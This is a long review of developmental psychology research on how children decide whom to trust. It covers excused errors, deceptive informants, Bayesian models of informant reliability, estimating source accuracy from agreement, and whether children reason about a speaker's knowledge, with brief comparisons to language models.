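*Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* tested whom children copy, using actions with objects instead of words. Children copied a competent person over an incompetent one, but showed no overall preference between a competent person and a majority that had made no mistakes. Individual children tended to make the same choice on both tests, which suggests that some are inclined to follow experts and others to follow groups, though two tests per child are too few to be sure.

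### Errors with an excuse

A person can be wrong because she lacks knowledge or because she was badly placed to find out, and only the first is a reason to doubt her later. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children’s Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, tested whether children see the difference. A child and a monkey puppet took turns working out which of two toys was hidden in a tunnel. Some pairs differed in colour, so a player had to look through a window to identify the toy, while others differed in hardness, so the player had to reach in and feel it.

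In one experiment, each of 67 children watched a puppet give wrong answers about three toys. For 35 of them, the puppet had an excuse, because it had felt a toy when it needed to look, or looked when it needed to feel. For the other 32, it had used the right method and still answered wrongly. In each of two later rounds, the child examined a toy using the wrong method and guessed, and then the puppet examined it using the right method and gave a different answer. Of the children whose puppet had an excuse, 71% accepted its answer both times, compared with 34% of the others, who did no better than chance.

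A year earlier, the same researchers had found the opposite with a naming task. One speaker misnamed familiar objects while blindfolded, and another, who could see, named them correctly. Children later preferred the second speaker, even though both could now see. They could have excused the errors and still preferred her, because only she had shown that she knew the names. In a second version of the experiment, both speakers misnamed the objects, but only one was blindfolded. Children showed no preference between them, although they understood why the blindfolded speaker had made mistakes. This suggests that they did not excuse the errors. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about words, which they will use for years, than about which toy is in a tunnel. They also suspect that the naming task lacks the social cues that would lead children to think about what a speaker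 knows.

When someone clearly has access to the facts, children can give that more weight than her past accuracy. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues cite a study in which five-year-olds wanted to know what was in a box. They chose to learn from a person who had looked inside but had often been wrong, rather than from one who had not looked but had been right before.

Children also make excuses for people like themselves. When a native speaker had misnamed familiar objects, 70% of three-year-olds and 64% of four-year-olds in the accent study said she was "just pretending". When the speaker with the Spanish accent had made the same mistakes, about 80% at both ages said she "didn't know" the names. The experimenter offered the children these two explanations, so they might not have thought of either unprompted. Still, this means that a social cue can change how much a past mistake counts against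 a speaker, as well as compete with the speaker's record.

Einav and Robinson (2011) tested the reverse case, in which an informant's correct answers are weak evidence of her own knowledge. Both of their informants always answered correctly, but one relied on a third party's help each time. Four- and five-year-olds preferred to seek new information from the one who had answered unaided, while three-year-olds did not distinguish between them. *When Helping Hurts* reports that children also think groups that receive help are less smart.

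### How far trust and distrust spread

In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal tested how far three- and four-year-olds carry their judgement of an informant from one subject to another. In their first study, the experimenter introduced Jenny as an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than another woman, Kate. Jenny then identified pictures of dogs by breed ("That's a Basenji dog"), while Kate described their appearance ("That's a brown dog"). Children who remembered which woman was the expert preferred her 64% of the time for the names of new dogs, but 44% of the time for the names of unfamiliar manufactured objects, which is no different from chance.

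In the second study, Jenny showed ignorance about dogs by calling each one a cat ("That's a Basenji cat"), while Kate made remarks such as "That's a nice one". Children preferred Kate 65% of the time for dogs and 67% for manufactured objects. In the first study, children had not extended Jenny's expertise beyond dogs, but here they treated her ignorance as if it applied to other things too. Koenig and Jaswal call this a "pitchfork effect", the opposite of the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people expect others.

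Young children similarly give more weight to a bad record than to a good one. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* reported that three-year-olds preferred a woman who had made only neutral remarks to one who had made mistakes, but did not reliably prefer a woman who had been right to the neutral one. Children that age seem to expect everyone to be right, so they learn something new about a person only when she makes an error. This may also explain why earlier experiments found that trust spread from the names of objects to their uses. Those experiments always included an informant who was wrong or ignorant, so the children may have been avoiding her without thinking highly of the other.

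The case for a general pitchfork effect is weaker than the name suggests, because the two studies did not give children equally strong evidence about Jenny. The incompetent Jenny made four blatant mistakes, while the expert Jenny only knew more than a woman who had said nothing false. Nearly every adult knows the word "dog", so a child could sensibly expect someone who calls a dog a cat to have trouble with other names too. A fairer test would have Jenny make mistakes that only a specialist would avoid, such as mixing up two breeds.

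How far children extend a person's expertise also depends on the question. Koenig and Jaswal describe a 1994 experiment in which four-year-olds heard about a child who was an "animal expert" and tended to say that he would also know how a carburettor works. That was a yes-or-no question about one person, and children do better when they can choose between two people with different skills. Koenig and Jaswal also describe earlier work in which three-year-olds judged that a doctor would know more than a mechanic about runny noses, and that the mechanic would know more about flat tyres. *Expertise in unexpected places* cites similar results from later studies. For example, four-year-olds wanted help with a broken toy from someone who could fix things rather than from someone who knew the tools' names.

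*How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz's review of 63 papers on word learning, discusses one account in which children mainly gain knowledge of particular subjects as they get older. This knowledge helps them check what people say and judge whether someone who is accurate on one subject is likely to be accurate on others. A child who does not yet know that knowledge of dogs is separate from knowledge of tools would have no reason to trust someone who is accurate about dogs any less about tools.

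### Informants who mean to deceive

Young children find it harder to deal with an informant who wants to mislead them than with one who is mistaken. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011) describes a study by Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman with 90 children aged three to five. The children watched films in which an adult advised other people which of two boxes contained stickers. A "helper" pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one, and each then advised the child. Three-year-olds trusted the helpers 94% of the time and the trickers 91% of the time. Four-year-olds could identify the trickers as liars but often took their advice anyway. Only the five-year-olds used what they had seen in the films to decide whose advice to take.

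Identifying the adviser as a villain doesn't help three-year-olds much either. In *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice* (Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt, 2013), a Big Bad Wolf puppet gave the advice about the stickers, and they still failed to reject it consistently, whatever form it took.

In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already prefer a kind speaker's claims to a nasty one's. But children did not understand that a known liar's statement was false until they were four, and they kept getting better at recognising lies from someone who meant to deceive them until about six. For example, a child who dislikes a deceitful wolf must still work out that she should open the right-hand box when he points to the left-hand one.

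Three-year-olds can resist an adult who is plainly wrong if they have other evidence. In *Dealing with conflicting information*, children saw where a toy was, and then an adult told them it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds searched where the adult said. But if the adult had been unreliable once before, they relied on what they had seen. The children in the sticker games had not seen where the sticker was, so to reject the advice they had to reason from the adult's dishonesty alone.

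The trouble seems to lie in communication from other people, whether or not it is spoken. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment in which an adult indicated an empty bowl ten rounds in a row. Three-year-olds were more likely to keep looking under it if she pointed than if she put a marker on it. Heyman and colleagues likewise found that children were better at rejecting a misleading cue when they thought it came from a machine rather than from the wolf. Children with better self-control and working memory were also better at resisting the wolf. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2017) attributes the problem to a trusting attitude that young children need in order to learn from conversation at all.

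Robots and voice assistants can be used to test whether children track accuracy separately from this social trust. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) had 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of just over four, learn new words from a robot, a voice assistant or a person, each either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the machines according to their accuracy but generally trusted the people, even those who had been wrong. This suggests that preschoolers may notice a person's mistakes and still be reluctant to act on them.

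## How much should a short record of errors change trust?

Suppose one informant has named four familiar objects correctly and another has named all four wrongly. A learner who expects most people to be right should prefer the first informant's word for a new object at odds of about 12 to 1. If the records are three out of four and one out of four, the odds drop to 3 to 1. These figures come from Bayes' rule and depend on how accurate the learner expected people to be. They give a standard for both children and language models, but only where the learner can find out which answers were right.

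### Counting right and wrong answers

To revise a belief using Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies the probability she gave each possibility beforehand (the *prior*) by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here the possibilities are the values of an informant's reliability *r*, from 0 to 1. If the informant is right with probability *r* each time, the chance of seeing R right answers and W wrong ones is proportional to r^R (1 − r)^W.

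The *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to write the prior. Beta(a, b) gives each value of *r* a weight proportional to r^(a−1) (1 − r)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a + b). Multiplying this weight by the chance of the record adds R and W to the exponents, so the revised belief is Beta(a + R, b + W). The learner is in effect counting right and wrong answers, starting from *a* right and *b* wrong.

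A fairly trusting learner might start with Beta(3, 1), as if she had already heard three right answers and one wrong one, and so expect a stranger to be right 75% of the time. After four right answers she has Beta(7, 1) and expects 87.5% accuracy, while after four wrong answers instead she has Beta(3, 5) and expects 37.5%.

Suppose the two informants now give different words for a new object, and exactly one is right. The chance that the accurate informant is right and the other wrong is 0.875 × 0.625, or about 0.547. The chance of the reverse is 0.375 × 0.125, or about 0.047. The first is nearly 12 times the second, so the learner should be about 92% sure of the accurate informant's word.

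She expects an accuracy of 0.75 from a woman who got three of four names right, and 0.5 from a woman who got one right. When the two disagree, the odds that the better woman is right are (0.75 × 0.5) to (0.5 × 0.25), which is 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Pasquini and colleagues' other two pairings fall in between, with odds of 7 to 1 for 100% against 25% and 5 to 1 for 75% against 0%. Four-year-olds followed roughly the same order, accepting the better woman's names 88% of the time in the easiest pairing and 62% in the hardest.

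The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because a learner who is 75% sure of one word and wants to be right should choose it every time. If children instead chose each word in proportion to how strongly they believed it was right, their choices would come close to the calculated figures. Four-year-olds fall somewhat short of those figures, but we can't tell from a group average whether each child was unsure or some children ignored the records.

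### What the learner expected beforehand

The same calculation applies to a longer record. Starting from Beta(3, 1), an informant who has been right 18 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 21/24, or 0.875, and one who has been right 10 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 13/24, or about 0.54. If they forecast a yes-or-no event whose outcomes are equally likely, the probability the learner gives each forecast should equal the informant's expected accuracy. She should therefore give a forecast from the better informant a probability about 33 percentage points higher than the same forecast from the other.

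The table shows how these results change with the prior.

| Prior | Expected accuracy of a stranger | Odds, 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | Odds, 3 of 4 against 1 of 4 | Gap in belief, 18 of 20 against 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 25 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 36 points |
| Beta(3, 1) | 75% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33 points |
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 27 points |
| Beta(30, 10) | 75% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 13 points |

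Beta(3, 1) and Beta(30, 10) both put a stranger's accuracy at 75%, but they respond very differently to new evidence. The sum a + b measures how much evidence the prior is worth. A learner with Beta(30, 10) is quite sure that everyone is right about three times in four, so four mistakes hardly change her mind. The prior's strength matters most when the record is short. With 20 answers from each informant, the gap in belief is 8/(20 + a + b), so it cannot exceed 40 points, and a prior worth only a few answers barely reduces it. The six models in Guan's forecasting study showed gaps of 15.5 to 41.1 points. A prior worth about 32 answers would produce the smallest of these gaps.

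An informant who has been right four times out of four and one who has been right 18 times out of 20 happen to have the same expected accuracy, 0.875, but new errors lower it less for the one with the longer record. If each then makes four mistakes in a row, expected accuracy falls to 0.58 for the informant with the short record and to 0.75 for the other.

The children in Ronfard and Lane's sticker game reacted more strongly to a single mistake than a learner with a Beta(3, 1) prior would. After one wrong claim, that learner would still expect Tracy to be right 60% of the time, so with two cups to choose from, the learner should keep following Tracy. Only about 26% of the children did. A much weaker prior, Beta(0.4, 0.2), fits better. It puts Tracy's accuracy at 67% before she has made any claims and at 25% after one mistake, close to the 68% and 26% of children who followed her. Those two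 figures determine the prior, which then gives 54% after one right answer out of two and 67% after two out of three. The children's figures were 49% and 74%. Someone with this prior expects people to be either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the first answer changes their estimate a lot.

A simple count ignores the order of the answers, yet among children who had seen the same total, more followed Tracy when her one mistake came last. It also assumes that an informant's reliability stays the same and that every mistake is equally informative.

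Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of count to test language models in *BayesBench*. They showed seven models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, asked for the chance of heads after each flip, and compared the answers with the count that starts from Beta(1, 1). Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Smaller models could also give noticeably different answers when they received the same flips all in one prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of models' errors on such tasks to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Poor priors could explain extreme predictions after a few flips, but a prior worth only a few flips should matter less as more flips accumulate.

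### Not knowing and not helping

An informant can be wrong because she doesn't know the answer or because she doesn't want the listener to know it. The listener can't tell which from a count of right and wrong answers, but the difference matters, because it makes sense to ignore a guesser and to do the opposite of what a known liar advises.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of a child who infers both things at once. In the model, a child who hears an informant use the label ℓ for an object works out

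P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h),

where *s* is the object's correct label, *k* is whether the informant is knowledgeable, *h* is whether she is trying to help, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, while an ignorant one believes a label picked at random from four. A helpful informant tends to give the label she believes, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid it. When the child already knows the word, as with a spoon, *s* is fixed and the label is evidence only about the informant. When the object is new, the child uses what she has learned about the informant to judge the label.

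Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, use a simpler version in which a helpful informant always gives the label she believes is correct and an unhelpful one never does. An informant who knows the words and wants to mislead will therefore name all four familiar objects wrongly every time, while one who is guessing will do so with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. Four wrong names out of four are about three times as likely from a deceiver as from a guesser, so the model tends to classify such an informant as deceptive.

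In Shafto and colleagues' model, each informant has one tendency to be knowledgeable and another to be helpful, and the child has a Beta prior for each. They looked for the priors that best matched four-year-olds' choices in two experiments, Pasquini's naming task and the one in which most of a group pointed to the same object. The best fit for both was Beta(0.6, 0.4), which has a mean of 0.6 and carries as much weight as a single observation. This is a mild expectation that people are knowledgeable and helpful, and it is about as easy to overturn as the prior that fits the sticker game.

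Shafto and colleagues then applied the model to two more experiments. For the choice between a child's own teacher and a stranger, they gave the teacher a strong prior of 0.95 on both qualities. For a puppet that an experimenter had called a "big liar", they set the prior for helpfulness to 0.1. Across the four experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.82. When they fitted the priors to only one of the first two experiments, the correlation was 0.72 or 0.63, depending on the experiment.

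This is a good fit for such a simple model, but a correlation shows only that the predictions rise and fall with the children's choices, not that they match in size. For example, every four-year-old trusted the puppet before hearing that it lied, which is more trust than the model predicts. The researchers also chose the priors for the teacher and the liar to reflect what the children had experienced, so the model's success in those two experiments is weaker evidence than its success in the others.

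Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet after the warning. The model reproduces this if it assumes that three-year-olds start with a much stronger expectation that people are helpful, with an average of 0.9 and the weight of three observations. But Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that a three-year-old who didn't understand the word "liar" would behave the same way.

Eaves and Shafto later fitted the model to 24 groups of participants from 11 studies, ranging from eight-month-olds to adults. They found that expectations about helpfulness changed with age but saw no clear change in expectations about knowledge. Because they fitted four numbers separately for each group, a close match to any one group is weak evidence for the model. The model's failures are more informative. For example, it could not reproduce how sharply five-year-olds turned against their own teacher after she misnamed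 familiar objects.

Suppose a learner starts with a Beta(3, 1) prior and sees her teacher be right 20 times and wrong once. If the teacher then gets four names wrong, the learner should still expect the teacher to be right 79% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a stranger who got all four right. The learner should favour the stranger's new word by less than 2 to 1. The five-year-olds chose their teacher only 18% of the time, so they either gave much more weight to the recent mistakes than to months of experience or did not count that experience as evidence about naming things.

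### When nobody says who was right

So far the learner has known which past answers were correct. Often she doesn't, and then she can only compare informants with each other. If they answer separately, repeated agreement can be strong evidence that they aren't guessing. In an example from Eaves and Shafto, three unreliable informants each point at random to one of three objects. All three will choose the same object with probability 1/9, and will agree four times in a row with probability 1/6,561.

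Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a general method that estimates each observer's error rates and the probable true answers together. They were working with patients' medical records, in which observers make errors and the true answer may never be available.

A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose an archive, a newspaper and a forum each answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. They are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the archive and the newspaper agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the questions. The archive and the forum agree on 58%, and the newspaper and the forum on 56%. A learner who sees only these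 three rates of agreement can work backwards. Write q for a rate of agreement, and let A, N and F stand for the archive, newspaper and forum. The archive's accuracy *a* then satisfies

(2a − 1)² = (2q_AN − 1)(2q_AF − 1) / (2q_NF − 1) = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64,

which gives *a* = 0.9. The same calculation gives the correct figures for the other two.

Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they describe as "slow but sure", reaches such estimates in steps and can handle questions with more than two answers. It can start by taking the majority's answer as true and scoring each source against it, which in this example gives 88% for the archive, 86% for the newspaper and 70% for the forum. It then works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores, and rescores each source against them. Repeating these last two steps enough times brings the estimates to 90%,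 80% and 60%.

The calculation assumes that the sources are mostly right and that their errors are independent, and the learner cannot confirm either assumption from the answers alone. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same rates of agreement, so the learner has to start with some trust in the sources to choose between the two solutions. To see why independence matters, suppose a second forum replaces the newspaper and copies every answer from the first. The two forums now always agree, and each agrees with the archive 58% of the time. The same formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for both forums and only 58% for the archive.

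Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this failure among AI systems. She put 160 multiple-choice questions to 13 agents, which are language models set up to answer in particular ways. The agents were built on only five models. Six agents shared a weak model and were right 43% to 49% of the time, while four shared a stronger one and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method ranked the six weak agents as the most reliable, and its answers were right only 50% of the time, compared with 62% for a majority vote. The method did beat majority voting on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused the failure.

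One remedy is to find the copies and count them as one source. Shared mistakes are the best clue, because there are many ways to be wrong and independent sources rarely make the same mistake, as *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) explains. Shared correct answers are only weak evidence of copying. But to use this clue, a learner must already know which answers are mistakes, which is hard when most of the sources are copies, because their mistakes then look correct.

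Berti-Equille avoided this problem by grouping agents that often gave the same answer, right or wrong, and counting each group as roughly one vote. This raised accuracy to about 72% and ranked the agents almost in order of their true accuracy. But agents may also agree because they are all good, and *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) warns against treating sources as copies when they overlap on true statements but make separate mistakes. When the largest group in a random selection of the agents was also the most accurate, discounting it usually did worse than majority voting. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two situations apart without knowing some of the answers.

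Knowing a few answers helped more than any of these methods. Picking the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave an accuracy of about 80%. Familiar objects in the naming task also let a child compare speakers using answers the child already knows.

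## Do children reason about the speaker, or does something simpler explain their choices?

A child who prefers the woman who called a ball a ball may have worked out that this woman knows more words, or may simply have paid more attention to her or formed a better overall impression of her. By the age of five, attention alone cannot explain children's choices, because when a speaker starts making mistakes, they can reject a word she taught them earlier. The evidence about two-year-olds conflicts. Even with older preschoolers, it is often hard to tell whether they are reasoning about what a speaker knows or siding with whoever seems better.

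### Four explanations

The most ambitious explanation is that a child who hears someone call a ball a dog concludes something about that person, for instance that she does not know many words, and uses this to predict what she will get right later. The Bayesian model in the previous section is a mathematical version of this idea. A child who reasons like this should trust a speaker only when the speaker's knowledge is relevant, and should often be able to say why.

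Heyes (2017) argued in *When does social learning become cultural learning?* that general learning processes shared with other animals could explain every study she knew of in which children up to age three or four copied some people's actions more than others'. Animals learn to attend more to cues that have predicted something useful, and then learn faster from them. In one experiment she discusses, similar to the one described earlier, an adult looked delighted while peering into a container. The 14-month-olds who found the container empty were later less likely to copy the adult in switching on a light with their forehead. Heyes suggests these infants had learned that the adult's behaviour did not predict anything worth having, so they watched the adult's body less closely, without necessarily thinking the adult was unreliable.

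Heyes left spoken claims out of her review, but other researchers, including Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, have applied the account to words. On this account, an accurate speaker's words match what the child sees, so the child attends to her more and learns her next word better. But the effect could also run the other way. Heyes notes that learners attend more after a surprise, so a child might attend more to a woman who calls a ball a dog.

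A third possibility is that children form an overall impression of a person as good or bad. Preschoolers would rather learn words from a strong person than from a weak one, and they expect nice people to be smart. A child might therefore favour the accurate speaker for everything, without judging what that speaker knows.

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, combine these ideas in a two-process account. Young children start with quick, automatic rules, such as believing what people tell them and, when two people disagree, believing the one who seems better. Slower reasoning about particular skills develops later and does not replace these rules. Children use it mainly when the quick rules give no clear answer, and only if they have the necessary knowledge and mental capacity.

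| Explanation | Do children watch the accurate speaker more? | Whom do they choose for an unrelated task? | Can later mistakes undo a word already learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about knowledge | Not necessarily | Neither in particular | Yes, if the child remembers who taught it |
| Attention | Yes | The accurate speaker, if she still draws more attention | No |
| Global impression | Not necessarily | The one who seems better | Yes, if the child remembers who taught it |
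| Two processes | Not necessarily | The one who seems better, unless both are good at something | Yes, if the child remembers who taught it |

### When both people are good at something

Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018), in *Children's selective trust decisions*, tested whether the same child might rely on a global impression in one situation and reason about skills in another. They showed 75 four- and five-year-olds videos of puppets. In one pair, one puppet called a pictured jacket a "ski jacket", a more precise name than most children would use, and the other called it a pullover. In another pair, one puppet lifted heavy things such as a sack of potatoes and the other failed to lift a cup. After each pair, the children said which puppet would know the name of an unfamiliar object and which would be good at a task that needed strength, such as lifting a brick.

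The children expected the strong puppet to know more names than the weak one, and the puppet who knew names to be better at lifting, though their preference for the better puppet was stronger when its skill fitted the task. When the researchers put the strong puppet beside the knowledgeable one, so that neither was better overall, the children mostly chose the strong puppet for lifting and the knowledgeable one for names. The 46 children who could correctly say at the end which puppet was strong and which was smart matched the puppet to the task, while the 29 who made a mistake chose at random.

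Those 46 children apparently understood the difference between strength and knowledge, yet in the earlier rounds they had still picked the strong puppet to name things. The two-process account predicts this, since the quick rule had already given them an answer. Some children were also allowed to answer "both", in case the usual question had pushed them into choosing. They said "both" more often than other children did, but not particularly often when it was the sensible answer.

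The final round may not have required much reasoning, though. The tests closely resembled the demonstrations, so a child could choose the right puppet for each task by remembering which one had lifted things and which had named them. The same memory would help her say who was strong. The global preference may also be partly reasonable, because a puppet's failure to lift a cup gives children some reason to expect it to fail at other tasks.

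Better evidence for two processes comes from Hermes and colleagues' observation that older children and those with better self-control matched puppet to task more often, but were no less likely to fall back on the global preference when one puppet was simply better. The researchers also predict that hurried or distracted adults will show the same preference, and that people will give answers based on the quick rules faster and explain them less well. One such result, described in an earlier section, is that adults who had to do another mental task at the same time believed the more confident witness.

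### Where children look

If attention explains selective trust, children should watch the accurate speaker more while she teaches a new word, and those who watch her most should be the most selective. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* by recording the eye movements of 36 five-year-olds and 32 two-year-olds. On a screen, one woman named four familiar things correctly and another named them wrongly. Each woman then called a different plush toy a "toma".

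A man's voice asked the children "Where is the toma?" on some trials and "Where is the blicket?" on others. Neither woman had used the word "blicket". A child who believes the accurate woman should look at that woman's toy when the voice asks for the toma. When it asks for the blicket, the child should look at the other toy, because the first already has a name.

When the five-year-olds later had to pick up the toys, 26 of the 36 chose the accurate woman's toy as the toma, and 25 chose the inaccurate woman's toy as the blicket. But they had not looked longer at the accurate woman, or at the toy she named, than at the inaccurate woman and her toy. The share of time they spent watching the accurate woman also did not predict their choices.

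Looking is an imperfect measure of attention, because a child can stare at a speaker and think about something else. Still, the researchers measured looking at the women and at the objects separately, which is the kind of measure Heyes had called for. In *Rattling the cage and opening the door* (2017), her reply to commentators, she added that only some of the simpler explanations concern attention, so evidence against an attention bias does not rule out the others.

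Schmid and colleagues also describe earlier work in which children could report what an ignorant speaker had called an object but did not use her word when asked for its name. They remembered "she called this a toma" without accepting "this is a toma". Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw much the same distinction between predicting a statement and internalising it.

### Learning backwards

In the usual task, the child sees one speaker make mistakes before she hears the new words. If she hears the words first and still prefers the accurate speaker's word, attention can't explain her preference, because she had no reason to attend more to one speaker than the other when she learned them.

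A simple learning rule makes this clearer. Suppose a child keeps one number *w* for each speaker, between 0 and 1, and learns that speaker's new words in proportion to it. After each familiar object, she updates it:

w ← w + 0.3(c − w),

where *c* is 1 if the speaker named the object correctly and 0 if not. Theories of animal learning use rules of this general kind, and the 0.3 is an arbitrary choice. Starting from 0.75, four right names raise *w* to 0.94, and four wrong names lower it to 0.18. The child will then learn the accurate speaker's next word about five times as strongly as the other's, without any idea of what knowledge is.

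Now suppose she learned a word from the speaker before the mistakes, at a strength of 0.75. The four wrong names change only how she will learn from that speaker in future. To doubt the old word, she has to remember who taught it. Otherwise she could only doubt every word she had learned recently, including those from people who are usually right. If she does remember, she can look up the speaker's current *w* whenever she uses the word, and give the word a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.75.

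A child can remember who taught her a word without reasoning about what that person knows. The word might remind her of the woman who taught it, and thinking of the woman might make her feel that something is wrong. But even this chain of associations depends on a stored link between the word and its source.

Schütte and colleagues tested 42 five-year-olds in this reversed order. Two women each pointed to a different unfamiliar object, called it the "Mido" and said there was only one. The children then watched one of the women name a baby, an apple, a ball and a bicycle correctly, while the other called them a car, a house, a dog and a shoe. When the experimenter asked which object was the Mido, 29 children (69%) chose the accurate woman's object, 8 chose the other woman's, and 5 chose both or neither. When the experimenter asked again later, with the objects rearranged and no pictures of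 the women, 31 children (74%) chose the accurate woman's object.

During the familiar naming, the children had looked at each woman and her objects for about 28 seconds, and how they divided their looking between the two women was unrelated to their choices. The researchers had expected the reversed order to be harder than the usual one, but the children did about as well on it as on a version of the standard task, where 30 of the 42 chose the accurate woman's object. The comparison is not quite fair, because the standard task always came second and used the same two women.

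Sixteen of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object at first explained their choice by how well the women had named things. Among the 25 children who did not give this reason, 13 chose the accurate woman's object and 12 did not. But the researchers asked for reasons after the choice, and a child who had picked the inaccurate woman's object could hardly defend it by pointing to her accuracy. Some of this pattern would therefore appear however the children had made their choices, so it does not establish that only those who reasoned explicitly were selective.

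Schütte and colleagues also checked several times that the children remembered which woman had said what. Seven had to watch the first film again, and the final sample excluded seven who failed a check. The results therefore show what five-year-olds do when they remember the source, but give less evidence of how often they remember it unaided. And because the women disagreed from the start, a child could have waited to see the mistakes before deciding whom to believe.

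Giving up a word one has already accepted is a stronger form of revision. Schütte and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Scofield and Behrend in which every four-year-old accepted a speaker's new word. The speaker then misnamed familiar objects, and an accurate second speaker used the same word for a different object. Half of the children switched to the second speaker's object, but guessing would produce the same result. Luchkina and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is more convincing because only one speaker taught the words, and children still relied on those words less after she made mistakes.

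Dautriche, Goupil and colleagues (2021), in *Knowing How You Know*, found something similar in much younger children. In their main experiment, 51 toddlers, aged about two and a half on average, watched a film of a woman teaching them the names "danu" and "modi" for two unfamiliar toy animals. She then named five familiar objects, such as a ball and a banana, correctly for about half the toddlers and wrongly for the rest. Finally, a man who had shown that he used words normally asked about each animal while an eye-tracker recorded which of two pictures the toddlers looked at.

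Toddlers who had seen the woman get the familiar names right looked at the correct animal 54% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen her get them wrong. Before the man spoke, the figure was 48%, so the second group showed no sign of knowing the words. In a first experiment with 48 toddlers, in which the mistakes came before the new words, the figures were 54% and 44%.

The difference was moderate (*d* = 0.51), but the interpretation depends on two assumptions. One is that both groups learned the words. The researchers did not test this before showing the mistakes, although toddlers in other studies have learned words from similar films. The other is that the mistakes made toddlers doubt the woman rather than disrupting a fresh memory. Both groups recognised familiar words well, which counts against general confusion, but words that toddlers have known for months are harder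 to disrupt than one they have just heard five times. A third group could have learned the words from one woman and watched a different woman make the mistakes. If those toddlers had lost the words too, distrust of the teacher could not have been the reason.

### The disagreement over two-year-olds

Schmid and colleagues found no selective trust in two-year-olds. Two women each called a different toy a toma. Of the 32 children tested, 12 picked the accurate woman's toy as the toma and 17 picked the other, and their eye movements showed no preference either. Another 36 toddlers heard each woman use the word twice as often, but did not clearly do better. In a third study, with 35 toddlers, the women used different words for their toys, so the children did not have to decide whom to believe. Their eye movements showed that they had learned both words, and that it made no difference which woman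 had taught them.

This is hard to reconcile with Dautriche and colleagues' finding that toddlers failed to learn words from an inaccurate woman. Schmid and colleagues suspect that toddlers who meet only an inaccurate speaker do worse because an adult who calls a ball a dog is bizarre. In some studies with one speaker, 18-month-olds who had met an inaccurate speaker did worse even on words they already knew. The speaker's strangeness could also explain why Henderson and colleagues' toddlers did not learn "fep" from an experimenter who had misnamed three objects. When there are two speakers, every child sees the strange one, so the strangeness cannot create a preference between them.

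The toddlers in Dautriche and colleagues' study did recognise the words they already knew. They were also about six months older on average than Schmid and colleagues' toddlers, and had to keep track of only one woman. Toddlers might notice that a speaker is unreliable but forget which of two new women it was, as Pasquini and colleagues suspected of three-year-olds. But if two-year-olds do distrust a lone inaccurate speaker, it is odd that three- and four-year-olds trusted a single inaccurate informant as much as an accurate one in a study that Schmid and colleagues cite.

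Toddlers could remember who taught them a word, even though three-year-olds in the tunnel experiment could not explain how they knew what was inside. The three-year-olds had to put the source into words, while the toddlers only had to respond differently to a word because of the person who taught it. Dautriche and colleagues acknowledge that their film made the source unusually easy to remember, because one woman taught two words and made her mistakes shortly afterwards. It is still unknown whether toddlers can keep track of the source when they hear many words from many people.

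### What an artificial learner would need

A rule like the one for *w* would be enough to produce the basic effect in an artificial learner. The learner would need a way to recognise a source, one number for each source, and a way to check some of the source's claims against other data. It would then learn more from sources that had done well on those checks, without needing any concept of knowledge or honesty.

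The simplest form of source weighting would behave like a child with a global impression, so if a website was often wrong about films, the learner would also trust it less about medicines. A learner that reasoned about sources would keep separate estimates for different subjects, and would need enough background knowledge to judge which subjects go together. A learner with two processes would need less computation, because it would reason only when a quick rule gave no answer. The puppet experiment suggests a weakness in this design. Children who could tell strength from knowledge did not use the distinction when one puppet seemed better overall, so a learner built this way would need some other reason to reason about the source, such as the consequences of being wrong.

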